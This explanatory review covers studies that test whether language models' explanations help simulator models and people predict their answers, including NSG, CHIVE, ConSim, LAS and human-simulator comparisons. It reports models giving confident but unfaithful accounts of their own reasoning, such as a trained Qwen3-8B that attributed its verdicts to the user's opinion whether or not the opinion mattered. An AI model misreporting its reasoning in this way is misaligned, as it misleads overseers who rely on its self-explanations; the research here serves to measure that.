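An explanation could help the simulator predict the target model's answer. Suppose two patients differ only in their age range, and the target model diagnosed heart disease in the first. Without an explanation, the simulator may predict a different diagnosis for the second because the one difference stands out. If the explanation attributes the diagnosis to chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing, which both patients have, the simulator has a reason to predict the same diagnosis again.

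Suppose that 70 of every 100 counterfactuals leave the answer unchanged. Among the five simulators, the highest rate of falsely predicting a change is 39% without explanations and 20% with them. A simulator whose rate fell by that much would make about 13 fewer errors per 100 questions. The lowest rates are 17% without explanations and 12% with them, and a simulator with that drop would make 3 to 4 fewer errors. The share of unchanged answers is invented, and the example assumes that the same simulator had the highest rate both without and with explanations. Still, the difference between these two reductions is about as large as the difference between the gains of Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3 Flash, so this bias toward predicting change could account for most of the difference in gains.

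### Does a stronger simulator give a tighter bound?

Mayne and colleagues suggest that stronger simulators give a tighter bound on how much information an explanation contains. This is true for accuracy, but not always for gain.

No real simulator can beat, on average, an ideal reader given the same material, so every simulator's accuracy is a lower bound on the ideal reader's. Gemini 3 Flash gives a better lower bound than Qwen3-32B both with explanations (84.2% versus 76.9%) and without them (79.4% for Gemini 3 Flash). Anwar and colleagues define the uplift from a chain of thought as the difference between two such ideal accuracies, and raising the lower bounds on both does not give a lower bound on the difference.

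A stronger simulator tightens the upper bound. If an ideal reader gets at least 79.4% right without explanations, the explanations can add at most 20.6 points. Qwen3-32B's baseline would allow up to 35 points. The lower bound is zero in both cases, because an ideal reader might have predicted just as well from the questions and the original answer alone. Gemini 3 Flash's gain of 4.8 points is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for what the explanations could add.

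Randomness in the target model limits the score of even an ideal simulator. Mayne and colleagues sampled two target models repeatedly and calculated the score of a simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer. This maximum NSG was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, or about 94% and 97% accuracy. Both models' actual NSG was about 35%, so randomness accounts for a minority of the remaining errors. A better simulator, a better explanation or both could in principle remove the rest.

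### Rankings are more stable than levels

Changing the simulator shifts all the scores up or down more than it reorders the target models. Mayne and colleagues measured agreement about the order with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the simulators rank the target models identically and 0 if their rankings cancel out completely:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of simulators, n is the number of target models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each target model's total rank and the average total. For five simulators and 18 target models, W was 0.75, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between pairs of simulators. Two simulators therefore broadly agree on the ranking but still disagree about quite a few models.

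The researchers then averaged the scores within smaller pools of the five simulators and compared the pools' rankings. Agreement rose to 0.95 for pools of four. Part of this rise is automatic, because any two pools of four share three simulators. The last column below gives roughly the W we should expect if the five simulators' scores were unrelated.

| Simulators in each pool | Kendall's W | Expected W if scores were unrelated |
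|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The simulators agree at every pool size, but 0.75 is the better guide to how much agreement to expect from a new simulator outside the pool. Most of the reordering was among models near the middle, whose scores were too close to separate statistically. Simulators may also give higher scores to explanations from their own model family, since Gemma 3 27B appeared to score explanations from Gemma models relatively highly.

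The finding that explanations help on average doesn't depend on which of these five simulators is used. The gain was positive in all but one of the 90 pairings of a simulator with a target model, the exception being GPT-5 mini predicting Qwen 3 0.6B. The finding that Qwen 3 0.6B explains itself worse than Qwen 3 32B also holds. But the finding that the best explanations remove about a third of errors is less secure, because the fraction would probably have been smaller if all five simulators had been as strong as Gemini 3 Flash.

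Rankings are less stable when the simulators get different information. In one variant of the test, the baseline simulator was given only the counterfactual, without the original question or the target model's answer to it. Qwen 3 0.6B then went from the lowest gain in its family to the highest. It gives nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so one answer greatly helps a simulator predict the others. The standard baseline already includes that answer, so the explanation can add little.

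### Explanations that mislead every simulator

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. Requiring all five to fail guards against the mistakes of any one simulator.

The rate of highly misleading explanations depends on which simulators are in the pool and how many there are. Adding a simulator can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged, because the new one may be right where all the others were wrong. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the average simulator was wrong 18% of the time. Five copies of such a simulator would produce a rate of 18%, while five simulators with unrelated errors would all be wrong together on only about one question in 5,000. The actual rate was 7.7%, and the questions that all five got wrong account for about 43% of all the wrong predictions about GPT-5.2, so the simulators' errors clearly overlap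 a lot.

They could overlap because the explanations really do suggest the wrong answer, because the simulators share an assumption that the target model doesn't, or because the target model happened to give an unusual answer. Qwen 3 32B departed from its own most common answer about 6% of the time, and 7.4% of its explanations counted as highly misleading, so random variation in its answers could in principle account for most of those cases. For Gemma 3 27B the figures are about 3% and 6.2%, so at least half of its cases must have another cause.

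The definition also doesn't require the simulators to have been right before seeing the explanation. If all five would have predicted wrongly without it, the explanation failed to correct them but didn't mislead them. To isolate misleading explanations, a researcher would have to count only cases where simulators switched from a right prediction to a wrong one.

Comparisons within a fixed pool of simulators are more informative than the rate itself. Mayne and colleagues checked whether highly misleading explanations were more common when a particular feature changed between the two questions. On the breast cancer records, they were 1.83 times as common when the change involved radiation therapy. The degree of malignancy influenced the target models' answers more than any other feature, but changing it did not raise the rate. On the income records, changes in race, sex or age made almost no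 difference. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use task-relevant features, and are not systematically hiding bias. The simulators may instead all make the same mistake in predicting how target models treat radiation therapy, and a pool of similar simulators would not reveal this.

### CHIVE: testing explanations of unexpected behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* tests explanations on much messier material. It introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated four-step pipeline that looks for surprising behaviour in a target model and runs experiments to find the cause.

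1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags behaviour that is unexpected and occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes/no question for recognizing that behaviour in a single response.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 different ways. The target model answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour appears.
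4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the investigator's account of the cause. The researchers keep only investigations with a high score.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a random-number function with inputs named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The original names had apparently misled the model about what the code does.

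The researchers turn such experiments into claims for a simulator to judge. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers discard anything in between. Renaming the inputs changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim that this edit matters is true. Removing all the code around the function changed it by about 6 points, so the same claim about that edit would be false.

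The false claims are hard to dismiss because each comes from a hypothesis that the investigator thought worth testing. The gap between the two thresholds also prevents many of the labels from depending on random variation in the target model. This is an advantage over Mayne and colleagues' main test, which took only one answer to each question.

### Explanations that help weak simulators and hurt strong ones

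The CHIVE researchers asked two target models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their behavior. They then trained each model on thousands of the pipeline's reports, which name a cause and cite supporting experiments, and asked again. Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, judged the claims with and without these explanations.

The explanations from the untrained models did not help the simulators. After training, the explanations helped weak simulators, including Gemma 3 12B and 27B, but worsened the predictions of stronger ones, including Qwen3.6-27B and Opus 4.8. The pattern was the same for both target models. Whether the training appeared to work or backfire therefore depended on the simulator.

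The researchers attribute the harm to explanations that are confident, specific and often wrong. A strong simulator understands them well enough to follow them to a wrong prediction. A separate test provides independent evidence that the explanations are often wrong, at least for the smaller model. In that test, a user asked for a verdict on a moral dilemma and gave an opinion, and the researchers checked whether the opinion had changed the model's verdict. The trained Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed it and 82% of cases where it hadn't. For the larger model, the figures were 61% and 31%, so its explanations carried some information about the cause. Strong simulators still did worse on the CHIVE claims when given its explanations.

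A simple model shows how even fairly good explanations could have this effect. Let b be the simulator's baseline accuracy and q the share of questions on which the explanation points to the right answer. Suppose the simulator follows the explanation on a share d of the questions, regardless of whether it is right. Then

gain = d(q − b)

If explanations point to the right answer 70% of the time and simulators follow them on half the questions, a simulator that is 60% accurate without explanations gains 5 points, and one that is 80% accurate loses 5. This can happen even if the strong simulator understands the explanations no better than the weak one, because it has more correct predictions that wrong explanations can overturn. It could avoid the loss by recognizing which explanations to ignore, but the CHIVE results suggest that even Opus 4.8 could not do this reliably.

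How readily a simulator follows an explanation can matter as much as how strong the simulator is. In another CHIVE experiment, three strong models judged claims about Gemma 3 27B using tools that read its internal activity. One tool, a natural-language autoencoder, turns that activity into short written descriptions. The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a simulator rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

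| Simulator | Transcript only | With written descriptions of internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 |

The three models were about equally accurate without the tool, but Gemini 3.1 Pro became much less accurate with it while the others barely changed. Each model chose which parts of the transcript to inspect, so they didn't all read the same descriptions. Even so, baseline accuracy alone would not have predicted such a large difference.

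### Why the two studies disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from ordinary, untrained models help, while the CHIVE researchers found that they don't. The CHIVE researchers suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. Mayne and colleagues' target models classify short, structured records, while CHIVE selects unusual behaviour and mistakes in open-ended conversations. A model that calls a patient healthy can plausibly list the features that mattered, but one that misreads a function because of the names of its inputs probably couldn't report that it had done so.

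The overlap between the studies supports this account. Both used Qwen3-8B as a target model and Gemma 3 27B as a simulator. On the structured records, Qwen3-8B's explanations had an average NSG of 29.2% and helped all five simulators, including Gemma 3 27B. On the CHIVE claims, Qwen3-8B's untrained explanations did not help Gemma 3 27B. The choice of models therefore can't fully explain the difference in results, although the CHIVE researchers had turned off Qwen3-8B's step-by-step reasoning.

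Mayne and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they also tried their method on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One question describes a professor and a truck driver raising money for a community centre and asks which of them is incompetent. The same five simulators predicted two of the same target models, but changing the questions removed most of the gain. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, against about 35% for both in the main study.

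The tests also differ in what simulators see when they aren't given the explanation. The CHIVE simulators see the target model's whole response, whereas Mayne and colleagues' simulators see only a yes or a no. A full response may already reveal much of what an explanation would add, especially to a strong simulator. Poché and colleagues likewise found that explanations changed predictions little when simulators could easily work out an answer directly.

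The mix of questions may also matter. Roughly half of the CHIVE claims are true and half false, so a simulator gains little by becoming more reluctant to predict change. The written descriptions of internal activity made Opus 4.8 more reluctant in this way. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% where it didn't, and the two effects roughly cancelled. If only 20% of the edits had changed the behaviour, the same shifts would have raised overall accuracy by about 3.6 points, and the descriptions would have seemed helpful. Explanations that make simulators more reluctant to predict change could therefore raise accuracy in a test where most answers stay the same but not in a balanced one, even if they are equally informative in both.

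## When does a simulator predict correctly without relying on the target model's reasoning?

A simulator can predict the target model's answers correctly without learning how the model reached them. It may answer the question itself and happen to agree with the target model. The explanation may also contain the answer, or facts about the task that would help the simulator predict almost any competent model.

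### The simulator solves the task itself

Some of the best evidence comes from tests on text classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) had language models simulate classifiers that, for example, identify a person's occupation from a short biography. The simulator reads a description of the task, studies 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, and then predicts how the classifier will label 20 new texts. The explanations list concepts that influence the classifier, such as a group of words about surgery. The simulator never gets an explanation for the new texts, because that would reveal the classifier's prediction.

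The main simulator was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Explanations made no clear difference to its scores when the categories had their real names. The researchers suspected that the simulator was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts.

In a 2026 follow-up, Poché and colleagues reproduced the broad ranking of explanation methods from ConSim with new classifiers and a different simulator. They then added lists of influential words and written rationales as two more kinds of explanation. A separate language model wrote the rationales, so they were not the classifier's own reasoning. The simulators received the task description and the category names in all seven conditions.

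| Condition | Overall explanation of the classifier | Examples with its predictions | Explanation of each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | No | No | No |
| Examples | No | Yes | No |
| Concepts | Yes | No | No |
| Concepts and examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concepts for each example | Yes | Yes | Concepts |
| Influential words | No | Yes | Words |
| Rationales | No | Yes | Written rationale |

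Three of the four simulators, Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4, averaged about 64% to 68% under every condition. Concept explanations usually added only one to three points, and rationales gave no reliable gain. Llama-3.1-8B did best with examples alone, and every kind of explanation lowered its average score. This may be partly because it was the weakest of the four simulators.

The simulators also scored surprisingly well, above 70% on several datasets, when given only the task description and the category names. The researchers had chosen the texts so that the classifier labeled half of them correctly and half incorrectly. A simulator that always chose the correct category would therefore score only 50%.

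To see what a score of 70% requires, let c be the share of the classifier's correct answers that the simulator matches, and m the share of its errors that the simulator matches:

score = 0.5c + 0.5m

The c term contributes at most 0.5, when the simulator matches every correct answer. The remaining 0.2 must come from matched errors, so m is at least 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If the simulator matches only 90% of the correct answers, m must be 50%. The simulators therefore made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions.

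A simulator could predict the classifier's errors without relying on the classifier's reasoning, because different models often make the same mistakes. For example, a biography that mentions both surgery and general practice could mislead any of them. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may also come from wrong labels in the dataset, in which case a simulator that classifies the text sensibly will give the same answer as the classifier.

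On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the simulators did not share the classifier's mistakes. Given only the category names, every simulator correctly identified more than 90% of the reviews as positive or negative. Because the simulators were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's answers, they agreed with the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time across all conditions, which is about chance.

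Other results also suggest that the simulators relied mainly on their task prior, meaning what they already knew about the task:

- Predictions under any two conditions were the same 77% to 90% of the time, even when one condition gave only the category names.
- Good and bad explanations could lead to the same score. For one group of medical biographies, one method associated dentists with words like "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another offered only that words like "Professor" and "Faculty" counted against dentist. The average score was 71.2% with either method.
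- Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, as with anger, annoyance and neutral comments.

The simulator generally scored lower when told to reproduce another classifier's output even where it disagreed. Hase and Potts give their simulator a similar warning, so it is worth checking whether the warning has the intended effect.

Poché and colleagues caution that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations. A simulator may read an explanation and reach the answer it would have given anyway, or the explanations may contain little it didn't already know. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters, did not reason before answering, and had probably seen the datasets in training. Stronger simulators might use explanations more, but they would also be better at solving the task themselves.

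Solving the task inflates simulation precision but tends to make simulatability gain smaller, because the simulator can also solve the task in the baseline.

A simulator can benefit from its task prior without knowing the right answer. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues on real records, the target models' answers matched the true outcomes only about 58% of the time, so a simulator that always predicted the true outcome would have matched only about 58% of those answers. Without explanations, the actual simulators predicted 65% to 79% of them. They had the target model's answer to the original question, but judging the records much as other language models do probably helped too.

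### The explanation gives the answer away

An explanation can also contain the answer the simulator has to predict. This is a particular problem when the simulator predicts the answer to the same question the explanation is about. In one example from Hase and colleagues, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation is that running too hard is likely to leave you exhausted. Anyone who reads it can pick the target model's answer without understanding why the model chose it.

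Hase and colleagues call this leakage, and they designed a measure called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to control for it. For each item, they first calculate the effect of the explanation:

effect = correctness with the question and explanation − correctness with the question only

Correctness is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so the effect is 1, 0 or −1. They then have the simulator predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. If it succeeds, they count the explanation as leaking. Finally, they average the effect within each group and give the two groups equal weight:

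LAS = ½ × (average effect of leaking explanations + average effect of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak, and the leaking ones raise accuracy by 20 points while the others lower it by 10. The ordinary gain is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10, or 17 points, but LAS is only (20 − 10)/2, or 5 points. A target model therefore can't get a high score just by restating its answers.

The adjustment made a large difference on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The simulator predicted 92.3% of answers from one model trained to justify its answers when given that model's explanations, and 90.1% of people's answers when given explanations those people wrote. The model's explanations led to slightly higher accuracy, but their LAS was −1.3 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations.

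Leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, and Hase and colleagues don't treat it as a fault. By their simulator's estimate, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and about 97% on SNLI. Such high rates are a statistical problem for LAS because, if 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score, so a few unusual items can change it a lot.

LAS also depends on the simulator to detect leaks. Three of the researchers checked 600 items and could predict the answer from the explanation alone in 428 of them. The simulator, T5, missed 87 of those leaks and predicted the answer in 45 cases where the researchers could not. A different simulator would sort the same explanations differently and could produce a different LAS.

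Counterfactual tests avoid the simplest form of leakage because they use a new question. If an explanation correctly states how the target model would answer that question, the simulator can fairly use it, because it accurately describes the model's behaviour. But an explanation can also happen to include facts that settle the new question, and a simulator can use those facts to predict the answer without learning anything about the target model.

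### Hiding the category names

In ConSim, Poché and colleagues tried to stop simulators from solving the task themselves by replacing category names with anonymous labels, such as "Class_0" for "surgeon". A simulator can still recognize a surgeon's biography, but it has to work out from the examples or explanations which label means surgeon. With anonymous labels, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's scores.

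The gain suggests that the simulator had started to use the explanations, but it doesn't show what the simulator used them for. In their 2026 follow-up, Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately useless explanation method called classes-as-concepts. Its only concepts are the categories, so the explanation for "surgeon" is "surgeon". When the category names were visible, this method scored within 0.2 points of no explanation.

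When the class names were hidden, it scored 13.8 points higher than no explanation and 2.2 points higher than the best real explanation method. Its explanations associated Class_0 with "surgeon", so the simulator could go back to classifying the biographies itself without learning anything about which words or ideas influenced the classifier.

The real methods may have worked partly the same way. A concept described by "scalpel" and "operation" may accurately reflect what influences the classifier, but it also reveals which label means surgeon. The best real method gained about 11.6 points over no explanation, less than the simulator could gain from the names alone. The test therefore can't show how much of that gain came from understanding the classifier. Masking the category names in the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because related words would still reveal them.

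### The explanation helps with the task in general

An explanation can also help the simulator without containing the answer, if it gives information that is just as useful for predicting another model. Researchers can test for this by swapping explanations between models. Mayne and colleagues did this and found that other models' explanations worked nearly as well as a model's own.

In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave chains of thought from one reasoning model to others and found that they often led the other models to the same behaviour. A simulator could therefore follow the reasoning to its own conclusion, which would often match the target model's.

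Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, swapped chains of thought between three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). They used 1,204 question pairs from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of human-written questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. The counterfactual was another question about the same passage. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, predicted the target model's answer, or "NA" if it expected the target model to find none. They measured how much each explanation increased exact matches, which are predictions worded the same as the target model's answer after minor clean-up.

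Each model's own chain of thought increased exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while explanations that the models wrote after answering added only 3 to 4 points. Quoting the sentence from the passage that an attribution method rated most influential on the answer added 10 to 17 points.

Much of this gain may have nothing to do with how the target models reason. The target models read the passage, but the simulator's prompt did not include it, so any explanation that quotes or summarizes the passage gives the simulator information it can use to answer the next question. Even randomly chosen sentences increased exact matches by about 4.5 points for Llama. In one case, the simulator first guessed that an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded in 1890. It correctly changed its prediction to NA after seeing the target model's chain of thought, which mentioned that the passage described only an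 Office of Western Medicine.

The size of the gain also depended on the simulator. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the simulator, Llama's chains of thought still added 17.9 points, but quoting the most influential sentence added only 3.9 points, compared with 16.9 for GPT-5 mini.

Hong and Roth ran another test in which the explanation couldn't directly supply the answer. They trained a small "student" model to imitate each target model's answers, with or without its explanations as additional training data. The student then answered new questions from the passage without seeing an explanation. Training on chains of thought increased its exact matches with Llama's answers by 15.3 points and with Mistral's by 3.3. The researchers argue that leakage is an unlikely cause of these gains. But the chains of thought may just have taught the student to read passages more carefully, which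 would help it predict any model that reads them well. Training on the quoted sentences made almost no difference, which fits the idea that the quotes had helped the simulator mainly by supplying parts of a passage it couldn't see.

The table shows the results of the exchange, in points of exact match.

| Source of the chain of thought | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
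| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Hong and Roth point out that Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the simulator was predicting Llama, but an average of only 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models. This suggests that about a quarter of the gain was specific to Llama. But the comparison also changes which model is being predicted, and predictions of Mistral's answers improved less whichever model's reasoning the simulator saw. The same comparison for Mistral would imply that a negative share of the gain was specific to Mistral, which is absurd, because Mistral's reasoning added 18.4 points for Mistral and an average of 20.4 for the other two models.

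A better comparison keeps the target model the same and changes only the source of the reasoning. In that comparison, Llama's own reasoning scored 3.1 points higher than the average of the two substitutes, Mistral's 1.5 points higher and Qwen's 1.3 points higher. Roughly 6% to 13% of the gain is therefore specific to the target model.

Even that may be too high. Qwen's own reasoning led to only about five more exact matches out of 1,204 than the better of the two substitutes, a difference that could easily be chance. On a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, Mistral's reasoning predicted Qwen slightly better than Qwen's own did. Hong and Roth also don't mention requiring the substitute model to have given the same original answer as Qwen. If the answers differed, the substitute's reasoning may have done worse only because it supported a different answer.

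### How much of the gain is specific to the target model?

Mayne and colleagues did require the same original answer. They also limited the main comparison to the three best models in each family, so that poor writing by a weak model wouldn't lower the substitutes' scores. The table gives the normalized simulatability gain with the target models' own explanations and with substitutes. The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.

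| Target models | Own explanations | Substitutes | Difference | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points | 9% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points | 12% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points | 8% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, by more than chance would explain. With all 18 models included, the differences ranged from 0.8 to 4.4 points. The Gemma models don't produce a separate chain of thought before answering, so access to one can't explain their advantage.

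The size of the advantage depends on which models' explanations the researchers swap. When they swapped explanations only between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, at several levels of reasoning effort, the advantage was 3.4 to 8.9 points, or 10% to 28% of the gain. It also varied by subject, from 4.6 points on breast cancer records to 0.9 on the self-driving-car dilemmas.

The choice of simulators may also affect the difference. The study's formulas leave out simulators from the target model's family when scoring the model's own explanations, and from the substitute's family when scoring substitutes, so the two scores come from somewhat different groups of simulators. Since the simulators' accuracy with explanations ranged from 77% to 84%, this could raise or lower a difference of two or three points.

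Explanations can be faithful even if part of the gain remains when they are exchanged between models. Suppose two models diagnose heart disease mainly from chest pain, and both explain this accurately. A simulator could predict either model from the other's explanation, so exchanging the explanations would make no difference. The result would look the same if each model had made up a plausible reason that happened to fit the other's behaviour.

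Substitute explanations can do worse than the target model's own only where the two models answer differently, so the share of the gain lost depends on how often they disagree. Suppose a simulator gets 72% of counterfactuals right without explanations, and two models with the same original answer also agree on 95% of the counterfactuals. If each model's explanations perfectly predicted its own answers, the simulator would reach 100% accuracy with the target's explanations and 95% with the substitute's. Normalized gain would fall from 100% to about 82%, so 18% of the gain would be specific to the target model. If the models agreed on only 85% of the counterfactuals, the specific share would be 54%. A loss of 5% to 12% could therefore mean that the explanations contain little information specific to the model that wrote them, or that the models mostly behave alike.

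Information from inside the target model does not always help either. In *Would this change your answer?*, the written descriptions of internal activity almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt that the researchers planned to edit and the behaviour being tested. But they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Both were often already in the conversation given to the simulator, which needed information about whether they were connected.

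## Do language-model simulators read explanations as people do?

Even a simulator that relies on the explanation may infer something different from it than a person would. This is a problem if researchers want to know what people will learn about a model from its explanations, because the simulator should then infer what a careful human reader would. If they instead want to know how much information the explanations contain, the simulator should extract everything it can.

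### The human standard and its rival

Chen and colleagues used human readers as the standard even when GPT-4 made the predictions, judging GPT-4 by how well it agreed with people. Their entailment rule requires readers to follow the explanation wherever it is relevant and lets them use their own knowledge only to fill gaps.

The researchers introduced this rule to settle disagreements like the one over turtles and sharks, but it only reduces them. Someone who knows how long both animals live can use that knowledge to make a prediction, while someone who doesn't has to skip the question.

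The two standards also differ on wrong predictions caused by a difference in knowledge, such as when the target model doesn't believe that pigs are omnivores. Under the human standard, it makes sense to count the wrong prediction against the explanation, because the explanation would mislead an ordinary reader. Under the unrestricted standard, the simulator is at fault, because a reader who knew more about the target model's beliefs would have predicted correctly. A language model may be such a reader, since it often shares the target model's mistakes.

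Mayne and colleagues lean toward the unrestricted standard, since they consider it a limitation that more capable simulators might have extracted more from the explanations. Under the human standard, a simulator should not extract more than a person could.

### How closely people agree with one another

The human standard works only if careful people read an explanation in roughly the same way. Chen and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

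κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each answer yes half the time would agree on 50% of questions by chance. If they agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The table gives their results for StrategyQA and a second dataset, in which the target model picks the better of two replies to a post. "GPT-3" here is the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.5.

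| Readers compared | StrategyQA | Human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.058 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |

Both models are long out of date, so their figures matter less than the low agreement between people. If the two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.504 means that two people agree on about 75% of questions, and a kappa of 0.265 means they agree on about 63%. Chen and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of the task.

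When people agree this little, they hardly share a single reading for a model to match, and a model can easily agree with people as well as they agree with each other. On the preference data, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other, which the researchers took as a sign that its judgments were less noisy than people's. They therefore used GPT-4 as the simulator on the preference data, where people agreed least, and kept people for StrategyQA.

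The kappas also allow a rough estimate of how often each reader is right. Assume that every question has one correct reading, that the two answers are equally common, and that readers make mistakes independently. If each person is right a share a of the time and the model a share m, then

κ between two people = (2a − 1)²

κ between a person and the model = (2a − 1)(2m − 1)

On StrategyQA, people would be right about 86% of the time and GPT-4 about 84%. On the preference data, the figures would be 76% for people and 79% for GPT-4.

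The second pair of figures can't be correct. A simulator that misread 21% of explanations at random could not reach a precision above 79%, even if every explanation were accurate. But Chen and colleagues measured an average precision of 89% on the preference data with GPT-4 as the simulator, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The readers may have disagreed mainly about which questions the explanations settle, and precision leaves out the unsettled ones. Or GPT-4 may have read the explanations differently from people in ways that matched the target models' answers, for instance by judging the replies itself. Using GPT-4 instead of people would then have raised the score without the explanations being any better.

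### People and models as simulators of GPT-4

In a study from January 2026, Hong and Roth compared people and models more directly. They showed 28 student volunteers StrategyQA questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict its answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Each of the 50 original questions had seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of these freely, and the other four were specific kinds of edit, such as adding a relevant fact or changing "all" to "some".

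GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 took a similar test on a larger set of questions. Averaged over three target models, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 30 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. People gained 2 points. The table compares people's results with the two models' average results for GPT-4's chains of thought, though the volunteers also saw explanations that GPT-4 wrote after answering.

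| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Share answered without | Share answered with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.4% | 63.4% | 2.0 points | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.9% | 73.9% | 30.0 points | 52% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.0% | 69.9% | 15.9 points | 64% | 81% |

Much of the difference in gains comes from different rules. The volunteers had to answer every question, while the models could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as wrong. The models refused much less often with explanations. On the questions they answered, both models were right about 84% of the time without explanations and 86% to 87% with them, a gain about as small as people's.

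We can estimate what the models would have gained under the volunteers' rules by replacing each refusal with a guess. If half of those guesses were right, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have gained about 13 points and GPT-4.1 about 7. If 70% were right, the models would have gained about 7 and 4 points. The models therefore probably gained more than people, but by a much smaller margin than in the published averages.

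The explanations made the volunteers feel that they understood GPT-4 much better but barely improved their predictions. The volunteers made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers' written reasons show that some found a criterion in the explanation and applied it correctly to the new question, while others relied on a plausible detail that turned out not to matter. One volunteer read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs and inferred that it would judge police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that persuades a reader without revealing what determines the model's answer.

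Explanations also did not bring people's and models' predictions closer together. The volunteers and GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction about 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. The volunteers and GPT-4.1 agreed about 57% of the time on average, with or without explanations. On follow-ups with an added fact, their agreement dropped from 66% to 48% when both had the explanation.

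If people are right 63% of the time and a model 80%, they will agree on about 58% of yes/no questions even if their mistakes are unrelated, so even 60% agreement is only slightly more than chance would produce. These results give little reason to think that the same explanations misled both the models and people. In their later study with Wikipedia passages, Hong and Roth call it an open question how closely a model's predictions reflect the way people think.

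### People can agree and still be wrong

Agreement with people shows that a model reads an explanation as they do, but both may misunderstand it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read a model's reasoning and tried to identify which steps causally depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. Even when a substantial majority chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

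This task was harder than predicting an answer, which a reader can often do without knowing how the steps fit together. But the result shows that a group of people can share a convincing account of a model's reasoning that is mostly wrong. Under the human standard, a simulator that makes the same mistakes is useful because it shows where explanations will mislead people, but those mistakes only add error when measuring how much information an explanation contains.

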